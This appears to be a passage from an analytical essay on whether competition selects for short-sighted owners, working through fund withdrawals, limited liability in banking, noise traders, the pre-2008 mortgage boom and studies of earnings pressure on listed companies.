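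Stein's model describes adaptation, since every manager gives in to the same pressure and no company grows at another's expense. Selection could follow if one board refused to inflate earnings, because the market would then undervalue the company's shares and a buyer could take it over. A company with large cash reserves or strong takeover defences is less at risk.

The financial economist Michael Jensen took the opposite view, that pressure from the stock market stops managers from wasting shareholders' money. Some evidence fits both accounts. Companies tend to cut costs and investment after a buyout that loads them with debt, and they may be cutting waste, good projects or both. Share prices also tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which Jensen took as evidence against short-termism. Stein replies that if managers accept only projects with very high returns, each announcement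 is especially good news.

Short shareholding periods are weak evidence too. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that somebody who owns a share for a week can profit from a twenty-year project if the price rises during that week. A more useful test is whether managers cut spending that investors can't identify. Investors may also watch results other than profit. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that choose between faster growth and higher margins while investors change how much weight they give to each.

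### Clients who withdraw at the worst time

Investment funds can lose their money much faster than companies can, because clients can often withdraw it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models funds that buy an asset they know is underpriced. Their clients don't understand the strategy and judge the managers by past returns.

In one of their numerical examples, rescaled here, the funds put all their money into an asset that sells for $90 but will certainly be worth $100 in the end. Other traders then become more pessimistic, and the price falls to about $76. The funds lose 15% of their money, and clients withdraw roughly another 3% of the original amount, so the funds have to sell part of their holdings. Anyone who could hold the asset from then until the end would gain 31%.

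The clients are acting reasonably, because a bad year might result from bad luck or a bad manager, and they have no good way to tell which. Managers make this harder by keeping their strategies secret so that nobody copies them.

Shleifer and Vishny describe how many funds that specialised in cheap shares bought into American commercial banks in 1990–91. The shares kept falling, and many funds lost most of the money they managed. Bank shares later did very well, but a number of the funds had closed by then. They report that a broad portfolio of cheap shares had beaten the S&P 500 over a single year only about 60% of the time, but was much more likely to beat it over five years. A client who reviews managers every year will therefore dismiss many who are following a good five-year strategy.

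### Two funds with the same clients

Clients can reverse the result of competition by moving their money between funds. In a simple example, two funds each start with 1 unit of money. Fund A earns 20% a year for four years, then loses 60% in the fifth. Fund B earns 5% a year for all five years.

If no clients move, A ends with 1.2⁴ × 0.4 = 0.83 and B with 1.05⁵ = 1.28. Suppose instead that 30% of B's assets move to A at the end of each of the first four years. At the end of the first year, B has 1.05, of which 0.315 moves to A. This leaves B with 0.735 and raises A from 1.2 to 1.515. By the end of the fourth year, A has 3.28 and B has 0.29. The crash then reduces A to 1.31, while B grows to 0.31.

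A finishes more than four times as large as B, although a client who stayed in A throughout lost 17% of their money. In the growth formula *s* × *r* + *n*, A wins because of *n*, the money arriving from outside. The clients put in a total of 2 units and end with 1.62, but would have had 2.11 if nobody had moved. A still finishes slightly ahead with a much smaller flow, in which only 7% of B's assets leave each year.

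Clients may return once they have seen the crash.

| Movement of clients | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.28 |
| 30% of B's assets move to A after each of the first four years | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| The same, then 30% of A's assets move to B after the crash | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| The same, then 75% of A's assets move to B after the crash | 0.33 | 1.29 |

B regains the lead only if more than about 38% of A's assets move back. If 75% move back, B ends up slightly larger than if no client had left. The total is 1.62 in each of the last three rows, so returning clients shift money from A to B without recovering the crash losses.

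If clients forget each crash, A can stay ahead indefinitely. Suppose the five-year cycle repeats, with 30% of B's assets moving to A after each good year and 30% of A's moving to B after each crash. A's share then settles at about 59%, measured just after the post-crash move. The clients' combined money shrinks by about 19% every five years, slightly more than if they had left everything in A, because they tend to miss part of the boom and move back into A before the crash.

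B also has to survive until the clients come back. If a unit is $100 million and B charges 1% a year, its fees start at $1 million. By the end of the fourth year it manages only $29 million, and fees of $290,000 may not cover rent and two analysts' salaries.

### Money that clients cannot withdraw

Selection in this example acts on anyone whose funding can be withdrawn. Fund B's strategy is sound and its manager never changes it, but the manager does not control the money. An obedient AI that ran B perfectly could lose its funding in the same way.

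If B's clients had agreed to stay for five years, B would have finished with 1.28. If only part of B's original money is locked in and the rest leaves at 30% a year, the locked part must be about 70% or more for B to finish ahead.

Some funds do restrict withdrawals. Shleifer and Vishny mention hedge funds that hold clients' money for one to three years, and closed-end funds, whose investors can sell their shares but can't take money out of the fund. Such restrictions are unusual because they can leave clients stuck with a bad manager. In the early 1990s, closed-end funds held $20 billion of American shares, compared with $617 billion for ordinary mutual funds.

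Hombert and Thesmar predict in *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage* that funds with stable funding will rebound more strongly after a bad period. Shleifer and Vishny expect something similar from established funds, whose clients are slower to leave. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1987) argue in *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* that going private can make a company more valuable by removing the daily share price.

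Founders who hold most of the votes, as at some AI developers, can ignore shareholders who want quicker profits. Their votes keep them in their jobs, but if the company needs new money every year, investors can still refuse to supply it. A university that lives on its endowment is better protected because it needs nobody's approval to continue. But even permanent capital does not stop a rival from attracting new money from elsewhere.

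### Losses and harm that fall on others

Limited liability means a company's owners can't lose more than they put in. Suppose a bank has $5 million of its owners' money and $95 million of insured deposits, on which it pays 4%. Safe loans return 6% and leave the owners with $7.2 million after a year. Risky loans have a 90% chance of returning 10% and a 10% chance of losing half their value, so their average return is only 4%. But they leave the owners with $11.2 million if they succeed and nothing if they fail, which averages about $10.1 million. If they fail, the deposit insurer has to cover the $48.8 million shortfall.

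Ten owners who gamble like this in separate markets can expect to finish the year with about $101 million in total, compared with $72 million for ten careful owners. The gamblers' loans do worse, but the insurer pays for the failures.

A gambling owner risks losing the bank's future profits, which economists call its *franchise value*. In the example, a safe bank makes $2.2 million a year, which is $1.95 million more than its owners could earn by investing their $5 million elsewhere at 5%. An owner who discounts the future at 5% values these extra profits at $39 million. A 10% chance of losing them costs $3.9 million on average, more than the $2.9 million the owner gains by gambling, so this owner keeps to safe loans. An owner who requires a 10% return values the franchise at only $17 million, and gambles. Here a short horizon raises the owner's average return by far more than the impatient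 owners in Blume and Easley's model would need to keep up with patient ones.

Competition can make patient owners gamble too. If rivals force the bank to pay depositors 5%, the franchise is worth only $20 million even to the patient owner, and safe lending no longer pays. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz develop this mechanism in a full model in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. Making banks hold more capital discourages gambling by putting more of the owners' money at risk, but it also encourages gambling by lowering the franchise value. The three economists propose limits on deposit rates as an additional safeguard.

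An owner who gambles with a single bank will eventually lose it. Gambling helps owners accumulate wealth only if they take profits out before the bank fails, own several banks, or can rely on a government rescue.

Harm to third parties works in much the same way when nobody makes the firm pay for it. Suppose a chemical company grows 2 percentage points faster each year by dumping waste in a river. After twenty years it is about 1.5 times the size of an otherwise identical rival that treats its waste. The polluter would stay ahead unless a court then took about a third of its assets.

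If dumping waste is never penalised, an owner's time horizon has little effect on who wins. A patient owner who cares only about money will dump it too, and a company with scruples will fall behind. A short horizon matters when the penalty is large but distant, because a short-sighted owner can ignore a cost that deters a patient rival. Even then, the advantage lasts only if the owner takes the money out of the company before the court acts.

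### Investors who prosper by misjudging risk

Some people take large risks because they don't recognise them. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991), investors who misjudge how much returns vary can earn more than equally cautious investors who judge it correctly. Those who misjudge it are then almost certain to end up with a large share of all wealth, even though they take too much risk and consume more.

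The explanation is that cautious people usually hold fewer shares than would make their wealth grow fastest. If somebody keeps a fraction *w* of their wealth in shares, its typical growth rate above the safe interest rate is roughly

*w* × *m* − *w*² × *v* / 2

where *m* is the extra average return on shares and *v* is the variance of their return. Suppose *m* is 6% and the standard deviation is 20%, so *v* is 0.04. A cautious investor who knows this might hold half of their wealth in shares, which gives 2.5 points of extra growth. An equally cautious investor who thinks the variance is half its true size holds twice as much in shares and gets 4 points. The ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's halves about every 46 years.

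A larger mistake can wipe out the gain from holding shares. Someone who thinks the variance is a sixth of its true size borrows heavily to hold three times their wealth in shares, and their fortune typically grows no faster than the safe interest rate. The coin-tossers who bet 90% on heads made the same kind of mistake. The result for the investor with the smaller error does not depend on a few lucky winners, because the formula gives the growth of a typical fortune.

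De Long and colleagues assumed that the mistaken investors don't affect prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) drops this assumption and studies optimists who overestimate the economy's growth. Moderate optimists can still take nearly all the wealth if people are more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies. With a risk aversion of 2 (logarithmic utility has 1) and a yearly volatility of 18%, this holds for optimists who overestimate growth by up to about 6.5 percentage points a year. Pessimists and stronger optimists lose. But traders in this model consume only at the end, and Kogan and colleagues note that mistaken traders died out in earlier models where people also consumed along the way.

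Mistaken investors who move prices can have another advantage. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) describes how their unpredictable opinions make an asset riskier to hold, which deters careful investors. The mistaken investors can then collect the extra return for a risk they created.

These results are about accuracy and caution more than time horizon. But a short-sighted owner can act like someone who underestimates risk if the bad outcome will probably come after the period they care about. This owner benefits only if they were too cautious before and they reinvest the gains.

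### Early leads and unreliable long plans

*Against long term thinking* describes a simple program that plays Kalah, a board game in which players move stones to score them or capture their opponent's. A game usually lasts 20 to 30 moves, and the player who clears their own side wins all the stones left on the other. A human could beat the program by planning for the end when it searched four or five moves ahead. At seven or eight moves, it won every game easily, though for most of the game its search still didn't reach the end.

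The program gained control of the board while searching eight moves ahead for points, because points late in the search usually go to the player who has control. It also made a new plan after every move. By the time its search reached the end of the game, it was in a position to take the remaining stones. The essay concludes that people should plan 10 to 100 years ahead, because the arrival of strong AI will largely settle who has control afterwards.

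The program beat opponents who planned further ahead but less well. The essay acknowledges that a player able to calculate the whole game would have taken control in the middle too. The example therefore combines an early lead with the difficulty of planning well far ahead.

In business, an early lead can be decisive if customers find it hard to switch. A firm that grows 20 percentage points faster than an equal rival for three years becomes about 1.7 times as large. If every customer then adopts the larger firm's standard, the rival may never recover, even with a better product. A patient rival that foresees this has good reason to spend heavily during those three years. Its patience makes it lose only if the race would damage something it wants to preserve for later, as the pesticide would have damaged the farmer's aquifer.

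Long plans are often unreliable because they contain more steps that can fail. If each step has an independent 90% chance of working, a five-step plan succeeds 59% of the time and a twenty-step plan only 12%. Replanning after each step can avoid much of this loss of reliability, and a patient owner can replan as often as anyone else. Some bets also become more reliable over longer periods. The portfolio of cheap shares, for example, was safer over five years than over one.

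### Insecure ownership

Suppose two people own mines in a country where the government has a 10% chance of seizing each mine every year. One owner reinvests in the mine, where money earns 15%. The other sends all the profits abroad, where they earn a safe 5%. Allowing for the risk of seizure, money left in the mine grows by only 3.5% a year on average, and the first owner has a 35% chance of still owning the mine after ten years.

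A patient owner who knows the risks will also send money abroad. Insecurity therefore most harms owners whose aims depend on one place or institution, such as someone who wants a mining town to have clean water in fifty years. The same applies to managers who expect a takeover and leaders who may lose office, since they can't take an unfinished project with them.

### Signs of each condition

| Condition | What to look for | Case that should show it |
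|---|---|---|
| Funders judge by measured results | Money leaves after a bad quarter or year, and managers cut spending that investors can't identify | Long-term-oriented companies; banks before 2008 |
| Losses fall on creditors or taxpayers | Owners gain from extra risk even when the average return on assets falls | Banks before 2008 |
| Nobody charges for harm to third parties | Profits would disappear if the firm paid for the damage | AI developers |
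| An early lead shuts out rivals | The leader keeps its share after others match its price and quality | Rivalry between states; AI developers |
| Ownership is insecure | Long-term investment falls as a takeover, election or seizure becomes more likely | Elected governments |
| Long plans are less reliable | Distant forecasts fail more often, and rivals with shorter plans earn more without outside money or subsidies | Long-term-oriented companies |

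## Testing the claim on banks before 2008

People who think competition favours the short-sighted often cite the American mortgage boom of the early 2000s. Banks that lent to almost anyone earned high profits for several years, while more careful banks lost customers. Then house prices fell, and many of the careless lenders failed or needed public money.

Three explanations fit this outline. Bankers with short horizons may have taken business from bankers with long ones (selection). Bankers who knew the loans were bad may have made them anyway to protect their bonuses, market share or jobs (adaptation). Or most bankers may have believed the loans were safe. A patient banker with the same mistaken belief would have made the same loans, so in that case we can infer little about time horizons from the boom.

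### How the profits came before the losses

Suppose a lender makes a $190,000 loan on a $200,000 house to a man who can afford the payments only at a low introductory rate. The lender collects a 2% fee, or $3,800, and sells the loan to an investment bank. The bank pools the loan with thousands of others and sells investors the right to the pool's payments, a process called *securitisation*. Both firms record their profit within months.

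Two years later the introductory rate ends and the man can't pay. If house prices have risen by 10% a year, his house is worth $242,000, so he can sell it or borrow against the higher value, and nobody loses anything. If prices have fallen by 10% in total, the house is worth $180,000, and whoever owns the loan takes a loss. So while prices were rising, bad loans looked much like good ones.

House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%, according to *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014). Lending to *subprime* borrowers, who have weak or short credit histories, almost tripled over the same six years, to $600 billion a year. Subprime loans rose from 9% to 20% of new mortgages, according to *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009).

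Many banks that sold their loans were still exposed to the losses because they kept or bought securities made from mortgages, often the ones that credit-rating agencies considered safest.

### Prince's remark and Rajan's warning

In July 2007 Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". The press reports collected in Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops* show that he was talking about loans to private-equity firms that were buying companies with borrowed money, though people often quote the remark as a confession about mortgages.

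On those loans, Prince does sound like someone adapting to pressure. He expected the boom to end but kept lending because his rivals did. The blog Naked Capitalism took his remark as support for a general rule that prudent bankers must relax their standards or lose their jobs (*Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent*, 2010).

Prince gave a different account of the mortgage losses. He told the official inquiry into the crisis that $40 billion of top-rated securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet would not have caught his attention, HousingWire reports. He also apologised to Congress for failing to foresee the crisis, in testimony quoted in *Then and now* (Evans, 2010). A former chief executive has reason to prefer a charge of ignorance to one of recklessness, so his testimony is weak evidence by itself.

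Charles Prince kept Citigroup lending during the boom, but that didn't save his job as chief executive. The bank reported a 57% fall in quarterly profit in October 2007, and he was out a month later, after $11 billion of new writedowns, according to CNNMoney.

Raghuram Rajan, then director of research at the International Monetary Fund, had warned of the danger in August 2005 at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) argued that modern finance had made the world much better off but might also have left it more exposed to turmoil that starts in the financial sector. Part of the problem was that financial firms could expose themselves to what Rajan described as low-probability risks. A fund that insures against a rare disaster, for example, collects premiums every year and looks skilful until the disaster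 happens. Rajan proposed reducing managers' incentives to take excessive risk.

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied the same morning. *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn 2005) drew on what he called the Greenspan doctrine, after the Federal Reserve's chairman. The doctrine relied heavily on private interest and technological change. The exchange shows that anyone in finance could have known of the warning, but it doesn't show that bankers believed it.

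### What holding back cost Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo is the best-documented case of a bank that held back. In its annual report for 2007, Wells Fargo (2008) told shareholders that it had refused to make loans on which the debt grows over time, and had made very few loans to borrowers with low credit scores who offered no proof of income. It estimated that it had lost 2 to 4 percentage points of the mortgage market between 2004 and 2006 as a result. In 2006 alone, this amounted to $60–120 billion of loans made by other lenders.

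Wells Fargo made about $292 billion of mortgages in 2006, so its mortgage lending was 17–29% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If the loss built up evenly over three years, its mortgage business grew about 6 to 11 percentage points a year more slowly than it could have. This is a large disadvantage. At that rate, the business would be half the size of an otherwise identical but less careful one in roughly 6 to 11 years.

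But mortgages were only one of its businesses. The whole bank earned a 19.5% return on its shareholders' money in 2006, and it remained the country's largest retail mortgage lender throughout the boom. The journalist Adam Lashinsky found it uncompetitive when he wanted a mortgage in 2004 and borrowed from a unit of JPMorgan Chase instead. Lashinsky (2007) reports in *Wells Fargo* that by December 2007 the bank's share price had fallen less than its rivals' and it was hiring their successful salespeople.

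The estimate of lost business comes from Wells Fargo itself, which made it when banks had reason to advertise their prudence. The bank was more cautious than many rivals, but it was not consistently patient. By its own admission, it carelessly bought home-equity loans, which are second loans secured on a house, through brokers on terms that were too lenient. It set aside $1.4 billion mainly to cover the losses. Its record on proof of income is also disputed. In 2018 it paid $2.09 billion, without admitting liability, to settle Justice Department allegations that it had sold loans with misstated incomes during the boom.

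Wells Fargo's chairman, Dick Kovacevich, who had been chief executive for most of the boom, kept his seat on the board. One case can't show whether other cautious chief executives were safe from dismissal. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) suggests that some chief executives may have expanded subprime business because they feared dismissal if the bank didn't grow, but the paper did not test this. A test would compare how often boards replaced the chief executives of cautious and aggressive banks before 2007.

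### What happened when new lenders arrived

If competition forced banks to lower their lending standards, established lenders should have become less choosy when new rivals entered their area. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues looked for this pattern in more than 50 million mortgage applications from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. They measured standards mainly by the share of applications that lenders turned down, and adjusted for local incomes, unemployment and house prices.

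Subprime lenders turned down fewer people where applications were growing fastest. A one-standard-deviation increase in applications went with a 4-percentage-point fall in the rejection rate. More competitors also meant fewer rejections. Where newcomers took a larger share of applications, established subprime lenders became more lenient, and ordinary lenders did too, but much less. Missed payments later rose more sharply in areas where applications had grown fastest.

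The best evidence for adaptation in the mortgage market is that the same lenders changed their behaviour when rivals arrived. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues think local lenders had little choice, because the newcomers often had cheaper funding. Newcomers paid 2.7% a year on their debt, while established lenders paid 2.9%. That difference saves a newcomer with $10 billion of debt $20 million a year, whether it is patient or short-sighted.

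The lower standards could also have a more innocent explanation. Lenders check applicants partly because they worry about attracting people whom other banks have already rejected. In a boom, more applicants are new to the market, so this worry shrinks and a lender may reasonably check less. The data also lacked credit scores, so it is hard to be sure that applicants were equally risky from year to year. In the version published in 2012, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues emphasised growing demand for loans, and found that lenders in fast-growing areas gave less weight to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income.

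The study provides little evidence about selection, because it shows how lenders responded to newcomers but not whether the ones that refused to lower their standards shrank or closed.

### Whether bankers expected the crash

A banker who knows that house prices are about to fall might still sell mortgage securities for the bonus, but probably won't buy a second house. Cheng and colleagues used this idea to separate what bankers believed from what their employers paid them to do. They picked 400 people, mostly middle managers, from the attendee list of the securitisation industry's main conference in 2006, and traced their homes through public records. For comparison, they took 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not work on property.

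The securitisation staff did not get out of housing before the crash. In 2005, they bought about 12 second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. They sold about 2 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, while the analysts sold 4 and the lawyers 6. Over the decade, their property investments did worse than those of the analysts or the lawyers.

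Bonuses could explain some of the buying. The average income of securitisation staff who bought homes rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But the analysts' incomes rose too, and someone who expected a crash should have realised the bonuses would stop. Many of the securitisation staff sold their new homes in 2007–2009, which suggests they hadn't realised this.

Cheng and colleagues point out that these people were not subprime borrowers, so their own purchases aren't evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. A trader could have believed that a particular pool of mortgages was rubbish and still expected house prices in general to keep rising. The gap between the staff's and the lawyers' purchases in 2005 is also small enough to be chance, though the gap between the staff's and the analysts' probably isn't. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with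 the idea that the industry saw a national crash coming and carried on for the money.

Chief executives seem to have been no better informed. Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied 95 large American banks and other lenders. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times a year's pay. Banks whose leaders had more of their own money at stake did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if short-sighted pay had caused the disaster. If one chief executive stood to gain about 4.7 times as much as another from the same percentage rise in their bank's share price, the first bank's shares returned 9.6 percentage points less between July 2007 and December 2008, other things equal.

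Fahlenbrach and Stulz used the size of cash bonuses to measure short-term incentives, and found that it made no clear difference once they allowed for the bank's size and valuation. More than three quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales during the crisis. On average they lost $31.5 million on their shares, although the median loss was $5.1 million. Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held a stake worth more than $900 million shortly before the crisis.

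Bhagat and Bolton (2011) contrast these findings with the view that pay encouraged executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. They cite work on Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers which concludes that this possibility should be taken seriously. An executive who had collected large bonuses and sold shares for years could lose a fortune in 2008 and still be rich. Losses on the remaining shares therefore don't prove that the risks left the executive worse off, but they make it unlikely that most chief executives knew when the crash would come, because selling earlier would have made them richer.

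Fahlenbrach and Stulz also measured loyalty to shareholders, which is different from concern for everyone the bank could hurt. Limited liability lets shareholders gain from risky bets while depositors or taxpayers cover part of the losses, so a chief executive who served shareholders faithfully might have taken more risks.

### Banks that suffered in both 1998 and 2008

Competition can select only for a trait that lasts. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) provides some evidence of such a trait in banks. It followed 347 banks through two crises. The first began in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, nearly collapsed.

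Banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again in the next one, even though they had a chance to learn from the first. Fuld, who ran Lehman Brothers in both crises, said in 2008 that the firm had learned a great deal in 1998. Each additional percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998 was associated with an additional loss of 0.66 percentage points a year from July 2007 to December 2008. A 1998 loss that was one standard deviation (12.5 points) larger went with a chance of failure about 5 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 7.5%.

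Having the same chief executive in both crises made no detectable difference, so the weakness seems to have come from how the banks did business. The vulnerable banks borrowed more, relied more on short-term funding and had grown faster in the three years before each crisis.

Faster growth combined with a lasting business model comes close to what the selection argument requires. But the growth came before a crisis that hit the same banks hardest, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues did not calculate which banks were ahead over the full cycle. They also note that the risks may have been worth taking for shareholders if the expected profits were high enough. A fragile business model also does not show that a bank's owners were impatient, because a bank can borrow too much when its managers expect good times to last for decades.

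Of the three explanations, mistaken belief therefore has the best direct evidence, followed by adaptation. No study here measured bankers' time horizons, and the nearest substitute, cash bonuses, explained little. If selection operated, it may have favoured optimism. A bank whose managers thought house prices could not fall would lend more and grow faster than one whose managers had doubts, even if both were planning fifty years ahead. Better forecasts from an AI adviser might have helped the optimists, but they would have done little for a banker who already expected trouble and was afraid to lose market share.

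### How rescues changed the list of survivors

Banks failed quickly once prices fell. By the end of 2009, 26 of the 347 banks had failed, counting forced sales below the market price. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns at a 67% discount to its last share price, and later bought the banking business of Washington Mutual after regulators seized it. JPMorgan came through the crisis fairly well, but it is a less clear example of caution because it had competed hard for some of the mortgages that Wells Fargo avoided.

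Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, a large rival weakened by mortgage losses, at the end of 2008. Wells Fargo's assets grew from $575 billion to $1.3 trillion within a year. Its market value was the fourth highest among American banks at the start of 2008 and the highest among its peers by December. These gains were much larger than anything it had lost by turning borrowers away.

Wells Fargo's shareholders did less well than its size suggests. HousingWire's *Wells Fargo Posts $2.55B Fourth Quarter Loss* reports that the bank lost $2.55 billion in the last quarter of 2008, when JPMorgan was the only one of the four largest banks to make a profit. Wells Fargo's *2009 Annual Report* states that it had record revenue of $89 billion that year, but it earned $1.75 a share, compared with $2.47 in 2006.

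Without government help, the list of surviving banks would have been different. Of the 98 firms that Fahlenbrach and Stulz started with, 54, including Wells Fargo, received money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, through which the American government put capital into banks. Careful and careless banks both took this money, so a bank's survival after 2008 is weak evidence of how it had behaved before.

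When measuring selection, it matters whether one counts banks or their owners. Citigroup survived as an organisation, but its old shareholders lost most of their wealth as the shares fell to a few dollars and the government ended up owning a third of the bank. If careless lending is part of how a bank does business, as the comparison with 1998 suggests, a rescue can preserve that practice even when the owners lose almost all their investment.

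### How long the cautious had to wait

Wells Fargo came out ahead partly because the boom ended when it did. If an otherwise identical bank had made the loans Wells Fargo refused, its mortgage business would have been 20–41% larger than Wells Fargo's by 2006. It would have lost that lead if it then lost 17–29% of its business, and several aggressive lenders lost everything. If the boom had continued for ten years at the same rate, Wells Fargo's mortgage business would have ended up between a third and a half the size of the other bank's. The other bank could then have lost between nearly half and two thirds of its business before falling behind.

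The bank could wait because it had other profitable businesses and $288 billion of core deposits at the end of 2006. A lender that made only mortgages and needed new funding every few months would have been much less able to wait, even with the same view of the risks.

Bankers can know that a boom is unsound without knowing when it will end. In its annual report ten years earlier, Wells Fargo's predecessor Norwest warned that banks were chasing bad loans and that the economic cycle was probably nearing its end. The next American recession began in 2001, more than three years later.

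## Testing the claim on long-term-oriented companies

Whether careful banks overtake careless ones depends heavily on when a boom ends and whom the government rescues. Most other companies can't expect a rescue, so they offer a cleaner test. If competition favours short-sighted owners, companies that look far ahead should lose market share, close or sell up more often than similar companies that don't.

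A company that pays out all its profit can give shareholders the same returns as one that reinvests and grows, so high returns would not show whether competition favours short-sighted owners.

Studying only the companies that still exist can also mislead. Suppose 100 companies of equal size each bet on a ten-year project, and 30 of them triple in size while 70 close. A researcher who looks only at the survivors will conclude that long projects triple a company's size, although the group's total size has fallen by a tenth.

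### Pressure to meet earnings targets

There is good evidence that managers of listed companies feel pressure to produce quick results. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) reports a survey of 401 senior financial executives, most at fairly large American companies. Of these, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project to do so, even if this meant a small sacrifice in value.

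The survey also described a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%. If the project left earnings exactly matching analysts' forecast, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If it made earnings miss the forecast by 10 cents a share, the chance fell to 59%. In an interview, one executive described a company that had four very valuable long-term projects and enough capital for all of them, but pursued only two because the finance chief worried about missing the next few quarters' targets.

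Only about a tenth of the executives the researchers approached replied, and what people say in a survey may differ from what they do. But the answers fit Stein's model, in which managers inflate earnings because investors expect everyone to. The executives worried more about their careers than their bonuses, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

Private companies have no daily share price to defend, but their loans can still give them a reason to meet earnings targets. Graham and colleagues' *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), the first article on the survey, reports that about 70% of private companies said meeting these targets helped them avoid breaking loan conditions, compared with 27% of public companies.

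Private companies seem to invest more than public ones. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared American public companies with private ones that looked similar, and found that the public companies invested substantially less and responded less when investment opportunities changed. Its data on private companies covered around 300,000 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's summary, *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*.

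The comparison assumes that closely held private companies face less pressure for quick results than listed ones. Companies also choose whether to list, so the two groups may differ in ways the data don't record. But if the stock market does make listed companies invest too little, they should lose ground to private rivals, unless easier access to new money makes up for it. If they did lose ground, competition would be working against the short-sighted companies.

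### Who gains from the pressure

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, looked for signs that companies cut research to meet profit targets. Research spending is deducted from the current year's profit, so cutting it quickly raises profit. Terry compared American companies whose profits just met analysts' forecasts with companies that just missed. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that just met forecasts, and their patenting over the next four years grew 23 points less.

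Managers have reason to care about such small differences. Those who just met the forecast earned 3.6% more than those who just missed it, and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave within a year. The average chance of leaving within a year was 12.3%.

Terry doesn't treat these gaps as the effect of meeting the forecast, since companies partly choose whether they meet it. For example, a company that is doing well can more easily make a last-minute cut. But the gaps are hard to explain if no companies adjust their spending to reach the forecast.

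Terry argues that boards put up with this because managers like to spend on research, which enlarges the company they run, and without pressure would spend more than is good for shareholders. In the model he fits to the data, earnings pressure raises a company's value by about 1%. But it slows the growth of the whole economy by 0.05 percentage points a year, because other companies would have learned from the lost research. After fifty years, output would be about 2.5% lower.

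This is close to what the claim describes, since each board gains by shortening its managers' horizons and everybody ends up poorer. But the mechanism is different. The loss arises because a company isn't paid for what others learn from its research, and even a very patient board would ignore that loss if it cared only about its own shareholders. The 1% is also a one-off difference in value that doesn't compound like a gap in growth rates, so it does little to help pressured companies displace others.

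### Close votes on executive pay

Companies that are doing well can plan further ahead, so a link between long horizons and success may not show that long horizons cause success. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) avoids this problem by using close shareholder votes at American companies. The votes were on proposals to tie executives' pay more closely to long-term results, for example by paying them in shares they can't sell for some years. In 2005, one such proposal passed at the telecoms company Lucent with 50.1% of the vote. A company where 50.1% vote in favour should be much like one where 49.9% do, so the outcome of a very close vote is almost random.

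Flammer and Bansal collected 808 proposals from 1997 to 2012, of which 65 ended within 5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. They estimated how companies' results varied with vote share on each side of the threshold, then measured the jump at the threshold. On the day of the vote, shares in companies where a proposal narrowly passed did 1.14% better than shares in companies where one narrowly failed. For a company of the median size in the sample, that difference is worth about $160 million.

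Operating profits dipped slightly in the year after a proposal passed, then rose. The companies spent more on research and produced more patents, including more failures and more successes. Their sales grew faster in the long run. This sales growth is more direct evidence against the claim than the rise in share prices, because a company gains market share when its sales grow faster than its rivals' sales.

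The votes weren't binding, and Flammer and Bansal couldn't see whether each board carried out the proposal, although long-term pay did rise afterwards. Their findings apply to large listed companies with activist shareholders, whose managers may well have been too impatient to begin with. The study therefore doesn't show that a company already planning twenty years ahead would gain by planning forty.

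### Companies that behave as if they look ahead

The most widely quoted figures on this subject are much weaker evidence. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, published an index of long-term behaviour with the non-profit FCLTGlobal. Harvard Business Review's *Finally, Evidence That Managing for the Long Term Pays Off* (2017) presented the result as the missing proof, and named Unilever, AT&T and Amazon as companies that had succeeded by taking a long view.

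The index gave high scores to companies that invested heavily and steadily, reported earnings close to their cash flow, and put revenue growth ahead of earnings per share. Klement reports in *Long-termism pays* that these companies outpaced their peers by 47% in revenue and 36% in earnings over a period starting in 2001. If the 47% is a difference in final size after about fifteen years, their revenue grew roughly 2.5 percentage points a year faster, which is enough to matter within a few decades.

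Klement points out that this is only a correlation. A company with a popular product has the cash to invest steadily and no need to make its earnings look better than they are, so it will score well on the index whether or not its managers think about the distant future. The index also partly rewards companies for pursuing revenue growth, so it isn't surprising that high-scoring companies' revenue grew.

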